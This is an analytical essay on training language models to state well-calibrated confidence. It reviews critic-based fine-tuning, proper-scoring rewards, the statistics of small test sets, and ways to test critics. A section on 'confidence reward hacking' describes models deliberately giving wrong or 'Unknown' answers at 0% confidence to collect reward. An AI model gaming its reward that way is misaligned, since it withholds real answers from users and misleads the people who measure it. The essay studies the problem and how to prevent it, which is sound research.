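Even if the verdicts come without reasons, learning to write them without seeing the reference answer could teach the student something about its own reliability. If GPT-4o called the confidence in every wrong answer "too high" and never did so for a right one, the student would do best to give those words a probability equal to its chance of being wrong. Its word probabilities would then contain a good estimate of its success rate, as they do in the correctness models of Xiao and colleagues. But the student may not use that estimate when it states a percentage for a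 new question, because the training doesn't explicitly connect the two.

The critic's reasons could help the student recognise which answers to doubt. Suppose again that student A gets 95% of easy questions right and 45% of equally many hard ones. If the student can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it can only adjust a single confidence level for all of them. A critique might point out that the student compared the hearing of two animals without any facts about what either can hear, and the student can then check its next answer for the same weakness.

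If such critiques taught the student to separate easy questions from hard ones perfectly, its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to about 0.80. With averaged targets of 80% and 20%, it would state 77% confidence on the easy questions and 47% on the hard ones. With fixed steps, it would state 100% and 0%. The AUROC would be the same, but 0% is a very poor forecast for answers that are right 45% of the time. Good reasons can improve how a student ranks its answers, but they don't by themselves correct its confidence levels.

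A critique can also show how large an error is, as when GPT-4o called for "significantly lower" confidence on the seal question. But if the critic's only reason is that the conclusion was wrong, the student can't apply that reason to new questions.

### Training on a numerical score

A formula can replace the critic when a reference answer is available. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*:

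$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

Suppose the model's reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.84 and −0.36. The squared difference is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

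The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and the researchers had removed the relevant ones from some of the sets. The trained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a copy trained only on correctness. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was almost the same.

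The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21. That is much better than the 0.46 after training on correctness alone and the 0.40 before any training, but still a large error.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a different form, 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. With training, ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

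Damani and colleagues also tested how much writing about uncertainty helps. Their model normally writes an analysis of its doubts before it states a percentage. When they told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they prompted the model trained on correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement came from the numerical reward, although the model wrote these analyses itself and may have missed weaknesses that a stronger critic would find.

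One of their mathematics experiments came closer to using a critic. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote analyses of the uncertainty in 500 of the student's solutions, and the student learned from these before reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without this preparation, and its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.10. We would expect ranking to improve more than calibration if written reasons mainly help a student find its weak answers. However, the prepared student's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the preparation, possibly because it lost some earlier knowledge in the process.

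Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* from a rule that resembles a coarse verdict. A user sets a threshold *t*, and the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence *c* is at least *t*. Otherwise the model abstains. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. The average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one.

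The same idea could in principle fix the tolerant critic. The critic would draw a new threshold at random for each answer instead of using constant limits of 80% and 30%. It would return "too low" if the answer was right and *c* was below the threshold, "too high" if the answer was wrong and *c* was above it, and "appropriate" otherwise. A right answer would then raise *c* with probability 1 − *c*, and a wrong one would lower it with probability *c*. The average change would therefore be proportional to *p* − *c*, so steps of a constant size would lead to calibration.

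Such verdicts would be right only on average, and a student might have trouble learning from them. In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model was supposed to abstain more often at higher thresholds, but its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training, and they got better results with the averaged reward.

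### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A student can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. Whether it gets more reward than an honest attempt depends on how the reward combines correctness with calibration. The table gives the expected reward for a student that gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right.

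| Reward | Honest attempt, *p* = 70% | Honest attempt, *p* = 30% | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than either honest attempt. If the penalty is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the student's chance of being right is below 50%, so the scoring rewards the student for giving up on hard questions and still trying on easy ones.

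Tan and colleagues give three conditions that prevent this. Higher confidence must increase the reward for a right answer and reduce it for a wrong one. The student must get the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. That expected reward must also be higher when the chance of being right is higher. The reward used by Damani and colleagues meets all three conditions.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. On a modified version of HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone got 63% of easy questions and 21% of hard ones right. Accuracy was almost the same with the ordinary penalty, at 63% and 20%, but fell to 53% and 10% with the doubled penalty. Some models trained on rewards that allow hacking began to answer "Unknown"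 with 0% confidence.

The doubled penalty doesn't always lead to hacking, however. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, it made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, it reduced accuracy to almost zero. The researchers leave open what determines when hacking occurs.

*UCPO* (2026) also identifies reward hacking and overconfidence as problems in reinforcement learning with rewards for uncertainty. To address them, it compares each answer only with others of the same kind, uncertain or definite, when calculating how strongly to reinforce that answer.

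Using critics' verdicts as rewards would create the same incentive. Suppose student A earns a point for each "appropriate" from the tolerant critic. It earns a point on 70% of its answers if it tries its best and states 80% confidence, but it could earn one on every answer by saying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Zong and colleagues' students don't have this incentive because they aren't rewarded for favourable verdicts.

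### Feedback on a record of answers

A verdict can properly describe a student's calibration if it covers many answers. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model such a verdict without training it. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. It answers, states its confidence and receives a score based on a logarithmic proper scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores +55 and a wrong one −87. At 25%, the lowest confidence allowed, both score 0, so the model gains nothing by being wrong on purpose.

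The researchers then put the record of all 50 rounds before every new question in the prompt. The record includes the model's running accuracy and average confidence, with a label that changes as the game goes on. The label is "overconfident" if average confidence exceeds accuracy by more than five percentage points, "underconfident" if it is more than five points below accuracy, and "well-calibrated" otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step about the new question.

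Student B would almost certainly finish the game with the correct label, "overconfident". Student A is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy over 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so its final label would be wrong about 44% of the time. The running averages in the record would at least show that the gap was small.

Across four models and three benchmarks, the full method reduced average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. The instruction to think step by step accounted for most of that, reducing ECE to 0.166 without the game. The game alone reduced it only to 0.279. Step-by-step thinking also raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%, and higher accuracy alone makes an overconfident model less overconfident, even if it states the same percentages.

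Adding the record to step-by-step thinking improved ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 but slightly lowered average AUROC, from 0.692 to 0.677. This makes sense, because a model can learn from a record of earlier answers that it is generally too confident, but not whether its next answer is wrong.

### Grading the student's view of itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), the student acts as its own critic, and the researchers check its verdicts against a measurement. The student states a confidence for each sentence it writes. The researchers estimate how consistently it would make the same claim if sampled repeatedly, and count the share of sentences where the stated confidence is close to that figure. They call this share its faithfulness. The student also predicts its own faithfulness, and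 the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2.$$

During training, the student writes several responses to each question, and those with above-average faithfulness get extra reinforcement. The researchers multiply this reinforcement by 1 + *Z*, so a more accurate prediction makes it stronger. If the actual share is 80%, the multiplier is 2 for a prediction of 80% and 1.36 for a prediction of 0%. The researchers report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

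This method rewards accurate verdicts directly, unlike training on GPT-4o's critiques. But the verdicts concern consistency, not correctness, so a student that always answers "no" because of a false belief about seals could state 100% confidence and be perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues add separate rewards for correctness and for calibration against the correct answers, partly to limit this conflict. Those rewards still require a reference answer.

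## What happened when students were trained on critiques

Zong and colleagues tested whether students that had learned to write GPT-4o's critiques then stated better percentages on new questions.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Qwen) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek) were each trained on 2,000 critiques per dataset. The training was light. One pass through the data takes about 31 updates of 64 critiques each, and a run took around half an hour on a single GPU.

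The researchers used three test sets. The first, StrategyQA, is the source of the seal question. The second, ComparisonQA, has multiple-choice questions that each need only one fact, about either well-known or obscure things. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) created the third by altering 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, an older collection of competition problems. Each problem has two altered versions, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. For mathematics, the researchers trained the students on problems from the original MATH training set and tested them only on altered versions of MATH test problems, so that none of the test problems had appeared in training.

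Other copies of each student learned from corrected confidence percentages instead of critiques. Their training text repeated the student's answer and attached 100% confidence if it was right and 0% if wrong, or 80% and 20% in a softer version. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for models that stated their confidence.

| Model and training | ComparisonQA | StrategyQA | MATH-Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
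| Qwen, untrained | 0.195 / 0.628 | 0.226 / 0.612 | 0.609 / 0.571 |
| Qwen, 0% and 100% labels | 0.194 / 0.629 | 0.216 / 0.616 | 0.617 / 0.558 |
| Qwen, 20% and 80% labels | 0.193 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.629 | 0.611 / 0.562 |
| Qwen, critiques | 0.194 / 0.630 | 0.179 / 0.644 | 0.588 / 0.593 |
| DeepSeek, untrained | 0.326 / 0.598 | 0.261 / 0.559 | 0.480 / 0.274 |
| DeepSeek, 0% and 100% labels | 0.332 / 0.577 | 0.242 / 0.509 | 0.487 / 0.270 |
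| DeepSeek, 20% and 80% labels | 0.333 / 0.578 | 0.235 / 0.597 | 0.467 / 0.301 |
| DeepSeek, critiques | 0.333 / 0.580 | 0.176 / 0.630 | 0.432 / 0.328 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.036 / 0.787 | 0.103 / 0.716 | 0.526 / 0.683 |

Training on critiques helped most on StrategyQA, where ECE fell by about a fifth for Qwen and a third for DeepSeek. The gains on MATH-Perturb were smaller. On ComparisonQA, Qwen hardly changed and DeepSeek got slightly worse.

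The researchers also ran the experiment with stated uncertainty, which makes eight combinations of student, scale and reasoning benchmark. In all eight, students trained on critiques had a lower ECE than untrained students or students trained on either set of labels. Training on critiques also raised AUROC above the untrained level in seven. The exception was DeepSeek's stated uncertainty on StrategyQA, where AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.572.

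Zong and colleagues think critiques work better on StrategyQA and MATH-Perturb because those questions draw out long reasoning, which gives a critic more to comment on. That may be right, but on ComparisonQA all three kinds of training left Qwen's ECE and AUROC within 0.002 of the untrained values, so the fine-tuning may have been too light to change the percentages Qwen stated there.

### More right answers at the same confidence

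An overconfident student can lower its ECE by stating less confidence or by getting more answers right. Critiques are supposed to teach it to state less confidence, but the accuracy figures suggest that the students lowered their ECE mostly by getting more answers right.

A student's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. If the student is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table gives this sum for three of the results, in percent.

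| Student and test set | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Implied average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 65.1, 69.0 | 22.6, 17.9 | 87.7, 86.9 |
| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 58.5, 66.8 | 26.1, 17.6 | 84.6, 84.4 |
| Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 37.8, 40.0 | 60.9, 58.8 | 98.7, 98.8 |

On this reading, the students' stated confidence barely changed after training. DeepSeek's lead over the copy trained on 20% and 80% labels has the same explanation. On StrategyQA, the DeepSeek model trained on critiques was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than that copy, and its ECE was 5.9 points lower.

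The implied averages are upper limits, because a student that is underconfident at some levels has a lower average than the sum suggests. Zong and colleagues chart average confidence for Self-Critique but don't report it for the trained students, so the calculation can't be confirmed from their results. If it is right, the verdict "too high" had little effect on the students' confidence percentages.

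More right answers leave a user less exposed to misplaced confidence. This gain would be expected from earlier work on critique fine-tuning, in which critiques of answers raised accuracy in mathematics, because GPT-4o's critiques of confidence also discuss mistakes in the student's reasoning.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the gains in AUROC, which were 0.032 for Qwen and 0.071 for DeepSeek on StrategyQA. The students may therefore have learned something about which answers to doubt, and written reasons should help with that. The gains are modest, though, and the test set is small.

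### How small the test sets are

Zong and colleagues don't state how many test questions they used, but the number can be inferred from the accuracies. Every StrategyQA accuracy in their main results matches a whole number of right answers out of 229. Qwen's 65.07% is 149 right answers, and DeepSeek's 66.81% is 153. Ai2, which distributes StrategyQA, lists 2,290 training questions, so the researchers probably held back a tenth of them for testing. On MATH-Perturb, Qwen's accuracies and those of the trained DeepSeek copies fit 230 questions in the same way.

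With 229 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. ECE has roughly the same standard error for a student that is overconfident at every confidence level. If the runs before and after training were independent, the standard error of the change in ECE would be about 0.044. Qwen's improvement of 0.047 on StrategyQA would then be about one standard error, and DeepSeek's improvement of 0.085 would be about two.

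These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because both runs used the same questions, which removes part of the noise. Someone with the individual answers could calculate how much. After training, Qwen answered nine more questions correctly and DeepSeek answered 19 more.

AUROC is no more precise. A single StrategyQA figure has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than Qwen's gain of 0.032. The eight consistent results on the reasoning benchmarks make pure chance less likely, but they come from only two students and two sets of questions, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

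ComparisonQA appears to be much larger than the other two test sets. Some of its reported accuracies differ by only 0.01 percentage points, which requires more than 5,000 questions if every run used the same set. It is therefore the most precise of the three tests, and it is the one where critiques had no useful effect.

Random variation in training adds to this uncertainty. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten epochs (full passes over the training data) and examined twelve ways of scoring confidence. One measure of how well a score identifies answers worth rejecting fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive epochs. Repeating the training with three random seeds also gave significantly different results. Zong and colleagues report one figure per condition, without intervals or repeated runs, so a lucky seed could account for part of any gain.

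### Did the student surpass its teacher?

Zong and colleagues conclude that a student can become better calibrated than the critic that taught it. By ECE, this is true of one student on one test set. After training on critiques, DeepSeek had an ECE of 0.432 on MATH-Perturb, compared with 0.526 for GPT-4o, the critic. Qwen's ECE there was worse than GPT-4o's, at 0.588, and both students had clearly worse ECE than GPT-4o on StrategyQA and ComparisonQA.

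DeepSeek already had the lower ECE before training, at 0.480, and the critiques widened that lead. Much of the initial lead came from DeepSeek being better at mathematics. It solved about 65% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 45% with an average confidence that could have been as high as 97%. If a model is nearly always certain, solving more problems lowers its ECE even if it is no better at recognizing when it is wrong.

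GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.683, far above DeepSeek's 0.328, which is well below chance. If we pick one of DeepSeek's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the wrong one will have the higher confidence about two times in three, ignoring ties. Before training, this happened nearly three times in four. A user would have done better to choose among DeepSeek's solutions at random than to rely on the more confident ones.

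DeepSeek's ECE of 0.480 before training is also odd. The untrained student got 35% of the problems wrong, so stating 100% confidence on every problem would have given it an ECE of 0.35. Overconfidence alone can't explain the higher figure. The student must have stated low confidence on many right answers. Even if it stated 100% on every wrong answer, its confidence on the right ones could have averaged at most about 80%.

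DeepSeek may really have doubted its correct solutions, since hard problems might make it write long, hesitant reasoning that still ends in the right answer. But a mistake in reading its output seems at least as likely. A program might record 0% when the student gives a right answer but leaves out the closing sentence, or read "0.95" as less than one percent. Zong and colleagues don't discuss the low AUROC, so this is a guess. If the output was misread, critiques could lower ECE just by getting the student to write its percentage in the expected form.

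After training, DeepSeek's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.480 to 0.432. That is still worse than the 0.31 it would have scored by stating 100% confidence every time, given that it solved 69% of the problems.

The trained and untrained students may not have been tested on the same problems. The untrained DeepSeek's accuracies on MATH-Perturb, 62.54% with stated uncertainty and 65.05% with stated confidence, can't come from 230 questions, but they fit 558, the size of the full benchmark. If so, the researchers measured the "before" figures on all the altered problems and the "after" figures only on those derived from MATH test problems. Part of the fall from 0.480 to 0.432 could then come from the change of questions.

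A fairer comparison is with the copies trained on labels, whose accuracies do fit 230. Their ECEs were 0.487 and 0.467. Training on critiques still gave a lower ECE, by 0.035 compared with the softer labels, but that difference is again within about one standard error.

The remaining claim is that a critic with a poor ECE can train a student without making the student's ECE worse. That doesn't show that GPT-4o's verdicts were accurate.

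### Self-Critique

Self-Critique, in which the untrained student reviews its own response, did worse than leaving the student alone. With stated confidence, ECE was higher in all six combinations of student and test set. The largest increase was Qwen's on ComparisonQA, the test set with the most questions, where ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.238. DeepSeek's ECE rose from 0.480 to 0.516 on MATH-Perturb.

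Four models showed no notable gain in accuracy on six benchmarks over five rounds. The two models trained to reason at length gave steadier results on factual questions than the two ordinary ones. Zong and colleagues attribute this to more careful reasoning on the first attempt.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had already found that models become more overconfident, and their ECE rises, with each round of improving their own answers. Recalibrating the model after every round reduced ECE more than recalibrating it once at the beginning or end. Self-Critique explicitly prompts models to improve their calibration, and its effects on confidence varied by model. Neither result gives much reason to think that prompting a model to review itself can replace outside information about which answers are right.

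### Transfer to mathematics

Zong and colleagues also used MATH-Perturb to test students trained on StrategyQA critiques. The table compares them with students trained on critiques of mathematics answers, again with stated confidence.

| Student and source of critiques | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 40.0% | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 42.2% | 0.571 | 0.593 |
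| DeepSeek, mathematics | 69.1% | 0.432 | 0.328 |
| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 69.1% | 0.434 | 0.350 |

Training on critiques of StrategyQA answers helped students on mathematics as much as training on critiques of mathematics answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the students learned a general way of judging confidence from their own reasoning, and that questions with explicit factual steps are especially good for teaching it. They say the labels, by contrast, transferred poorly. That is true of the 20% and 80% labels, but with the 0% and 100% labels, Qwen's ECE was slightly lower after training on StrategyQA (0.610) than after training on mathematics (0.617).

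The rise in Qwen's accuracy makes the explanation less convincing. Qwen solved 87 of the 230 problems before training and 97 after training on critiques that contain no mathematics. A better sense of its own reliability shouldn't help it solve problems. The ten additional correct answers could be due to chance, or the critiques could have changed how Qwen writes its answers. The researchers count an open-ended answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, so a student that only formats its answers more consistently will appear to know more. Such a change would carry over easily from one subject to another.

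### Preference optimisation

The researchers' second method of training on the same critiques was *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to make the preferred of two responses to the same input more likely relative to the other. GPT-4o's critique was the preferred response, and the student's Self-Critique was the rejected one.

Training on critiques made little difference to calibration compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With stated confidence, Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on StrategyQA was 0.181 after critique training and 0.179 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ComparisonQA, it was 0.192 and 0.194, respectively. Zong and colleagues recommend ordinary fine-tuning because it needs less computation.

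One of the four comparisons is unusable because the published figures for preference optimisation with stated uncertainty are identical for the two benchmarks, including an accuracy of 69.61%. No whole number of right answers to StrategyQA's 229 questions gives that accuracy, so the figures probably belong to ComparisonQA and were copied into the StrategyQA row by mistake.

The result also doesn't show what the students learned from, because the two kinds of response differ in more than their verdicts. GPT-4o's critique cites the correct answer, while a Self-Critique reworks the student's own answer and ends in a new percentage. A student could learn to prefer GPT-4o's text for its style or facts rather than its verdict.

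### What the design leaves out

Zong and colleagues report no check of the critiques. They don't publish how often GPT-4o returned each verdict, how often it judged the confidence in a wrong answer appropriate, or whether its verdicts agreed with the student's success rate. Even if the students improved, the verdicts might have been inaccurate, because the students could have learned from the facts in the critiques.

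The comparison with labels doesn't settle this, because the two kinds of training also differ in what the student reads and what it learns to write. Two controls would have separated these effects. The first would train a student on critiques whose verdicts had been shuffled among the answers. If that student improved just as much, the verdicts didn't cause the improvement. The second would replace GPT-4o's verdicts with a simple rule, such as "too high" for every wrong answer and "appropriate" for every right one. If a student learned equally well from those, it wouldn't need a critic's judgment, though it might still need the explanations.

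Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran a related experiment without a critic and included a shuffled control. He trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers to a trivia question were right. His planned version kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model learned to state high confidence on every question, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

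He then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. He hadn't planned this run, so he labels it exploratory. A copy trained on the same answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled among them, scored 0.501. Both copies fitted their training data equally well, so the improvement must have come from the link between targets and answers, not from practice in writing percentages.

In the same experiment, training also changed Gemma's accuracy and the style of its answers. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, although the training had included no MMLU questions. The shuffled copy wrote so differently that the program could read only 66 of its 498 answers. Cacioli does not present the MMLU gain as new knowledge, and the gain is a good reason to be wary of the accuracy gains in Zong and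 colleagues' results as well.

Gemma also ended up stating a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%, so the ranking was useful, but both stated numbers were about 18 points off.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated Zong and colleagues' experiment, with the original models or newer ones. The ACL Anthology's list of first author Qing Zong's conference papers includes no replication. It does include NOVA, a later method from the same group that trains models to state suitable confidence when the documents they retrieve are irrelevant or contradictory. NOVA uses about 2,000 HotpotQA examples, about as many as one of the critique datasets contains, but builds them from written rules without a stronger teacher. The researchers report that ECE improved by 10.9% on familiar material and 8.0% on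 unfamiliar material.

Other recent methods use feedback on confidence without grading individual answers. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), one model rewrites another's prompt after seeing diagnostics that include the other model's calibration. This generally improved calibration and task performance. The same kind of feedback was less reliable with GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the prompts there, the feedback brought no gain on one mathematics benchmark and slightly lowered performance on another task. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted the weaker model.

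*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve ECE and the Brier score while AUROC gets worse. The models kept choosing from a narrow range of percentages, so training had few alternatives to reward. Fine-tuning them first to use more of the scale doubled the number of different percentages they tried per question, and all three scores then improved. Light training on critiques could have the same problem. Qwen may have stated nearly 99% on average for mathematics problems both before and after such training, and a student that rarely states 60% has little chance to learn when 60% would be right.

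## How to test whether a critic tracks calibration

No published study appears to have tested a critic's calibration verdicts directly. Such a test needs only a student model that a researcher can run many times. The researcher measures how often the student answers each question correctly, uses that rate to work out what the verdict should have been, and compares the critic's verdict with it.

### Working out the correct verdict

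The researcher starts with, say, 200 yes/no questions and asks the student each one *k* times, always with the same prompt and sampling settings. The share of right answers estimates the success rate *p*, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

At a success rate of 70%, that is about 10 percentage points for *k* = 20 and 5 for *k* = 100. Yang and colleagues use this to choose *k*. To keep the 95% margin of error within *ε*, the student has to answer at least 1.96²*p*(1 − *p*)/*ε*² times. This number is largest at a success rate of 50%, where a margin of 10 points takes 96 attempts and 5 points takes 384. They chose *k* = 100 because further attempts added little precision for the resources they required.

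The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the student gets all 20 attempts right, the estimated standard error is zero, although 20 attempts can't establish a success rate of exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Yang and colleagues mention, works better there. It runs from 84% to 100% after 20 right answers out of 20, and from 96% to 100% after 100 out of 100.

The researcher then picks a response for the critic to grade and labels its stated confidence. With a margin of 10 points, the label is "too high" if the confidence is more than 10 points above the success rate, "too low" if more than 10 points below, and "appropriate" otherwise. The margin is somewhat arbitrary, so the researcher should fix it before looking at any of the critic's verdicts.

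These labels contain errors. If the student states 90% on a question where its true success rate is 85%, the correct label is "appropriate", but the label will come out as "too high" by chance 17% of the time with 20 attempts and 7% of the time with 100. Even a perfect critic would therefore seem to make mistakes. It is better to keep every question and report results separately for small and large gaps between stated confidence and true success rate. Dropping the borderline questions would remove most of the noise, but it would leave only large confidence errors, whose direction is easy to judge.

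The researcher can also check whether the verdict changes with the response being graded. For a question the student sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, the researcher gives the critic one correct and one incorrect response with the same stated confidence. The student's success rate on the question is the same in both cases, so the correct verdict is too. A critic that returns "appropriate" for the correct response and "too high" for the incorrect one is grading either the outcome or some difference in the reasoning.

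With 100 attempts per question, the test takes 20,000 student answers. Measuring success rates for a training set of 2,000 questions would take ten times as many.

### Scoring the verdicts

It isn't enough to count how often the critic's verdicts match the labels. If a student is overconfident on 80% of its answers, a critic that always returns "too high" will match 80% of the labels. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. As *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines it for LLM judges,

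$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_{j} p_{1j}\,p_{2j},$$

where *P*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. To get *P*ₑ, one multiplies the two raters' rates of using each verdict *j* and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The critic that always returns "too high" has *P*ₒ = *P*ₑ = 0.8, so its kappa is 0.

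For comparison, in *Judge's Verdict*, pairs of people judging the accuracy of answers agreed with an average kappa of 0.801. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers right or wrong with the correct answer in its prompt. On 235 responses, its kappa was 0.814 with one human rater and 0.733 with another, while the two raters had a kappa of 0.917 with each other. Agreement on calibration will probably be lower, because no benchmark supplies the correct confidence.

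A high kappa doesn't show that the critic tracks calibration. Wrong answers are more common on questions where the student is overconfident, so a critic can do well just by returning "too high" for every wrong answer and "appropriate" for every right one. The researcher should score this rule on the same responses.

In a hypothetical example, a student states 90% confidence on each of 200 questions. Its success rate is 90% on half of them and 20% on the other half. The critic grades one response to each question.

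| Correct verdict | Student's answer | Critic: "too high" | Critic: "appropriate" | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Wrong (80 answers) | 72 | 8 | Too high |
| Too high | Right (20 answers) | 0 | 20 | Appropriate |
| Appropriate | Wrong (10 answers) | 9 | 1 | Too high |
| Appropriate | Right (90 answers) | 0 | 90 | Appropriate |

The critic returns the correct verdict on 72 + 1 + 90 = 163 answers, or 81.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.815 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.63. The trivial rule does better on both measures, with correct verdicts on 170 answers, or 85%, and a kappa of 0.70.

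The critic departs from the rule by accepting the confidence in nine wrong answers, but these exceptions are unrelated to calibration. It returns "too high" for 90% of the wrong answers whether the student was overconfident (72 of 80) or perfectly calibrated (9 of 10). Kappa, calculated separately for the wrong and the right answers, is exactly 0 in both groups, even though raw agreement is 81% and 82%. Anyone who already knows whether an answer is right therefore learns nothing more about calibration from this critic.

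Kappa can be low even when a critic's verdicts are mostly correct. When nearly all the labels are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches bring kappa close to 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a low kappa for this reason, despite high agreement between an LLM judge and the researchers. A test of a critic should therefore include enough questions with each correct verdict, and the published results should include the full table. Sample size also matters, because with 200 responses the 95% margin of error on a kappa of 0.63 is about 0.11, too large to reliably separate this critic from the trivial rule by their overall scores.

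### Four controls

The table shows how well the verdicts match the labels but not why. Changing one thing at a time in the critic's prompt helps to find the reason.

Changing only the stated confidence is probably the most useful control. The researcher rewrites one response to state 10% confidence, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and has the critic grade every version. The question and the success rate stay the same, so as the stated confidence rises, the verdict should change from "too low" to "appropriate" to "too high", with the middle of the "appropriate" range near the success rate. This shows what confidence the critic treats as right without asking it for a figure.

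Suppose the success rate is 70%. A critic that tracks calibration should accept a stated confidence of around 70% whether the response is right or wrong. If it accepts around 90% for a right response and around 20% for a wrong one, its verdicts depend on whether the response was correct. GPT-4o called 50% too high for the seal answer and suggested 20%, which hints at this pattern. If the critic gives the same verdict whatever confidence is stated, it isn't using the stated confidence.

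A second control changes only the wording. Liu and Cohan used a method that could be adapted for this when they checked an LLM judge's decisiveness scores. They collected 110 sentences for each of 16 hedging phrases and compared the judge's average score for each phrase with published human readings. A researcher could put the same phrases into a fixed response and see whether the critic's verdicts change in line with the probabilities people attach to them. Another version keeps "90%" and adds "I'm not sure, but" to the reasoning. The percentage and the success rate haven't changed, so a different verdict would mean the hedge is influencing the grade.

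Withholding the reference answer shows how much the verdicts depend on it. If "too high" becomes much less common for wrong answers on questions where the student is well calibrated, the reference was making the critic too harsh. If the verdicts match the labels less well overall, the critic needed the reference to recognise overconfidence. The researcher should also have the critic answer the questions itself. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, without a reference, judges agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly. A critic might therefore do well without the reference on easy questions and fail on hard ones, which an overall average would hide. (Swapping in a wrong reference, as Lee and colleagues did, is a harsher version of this control.)

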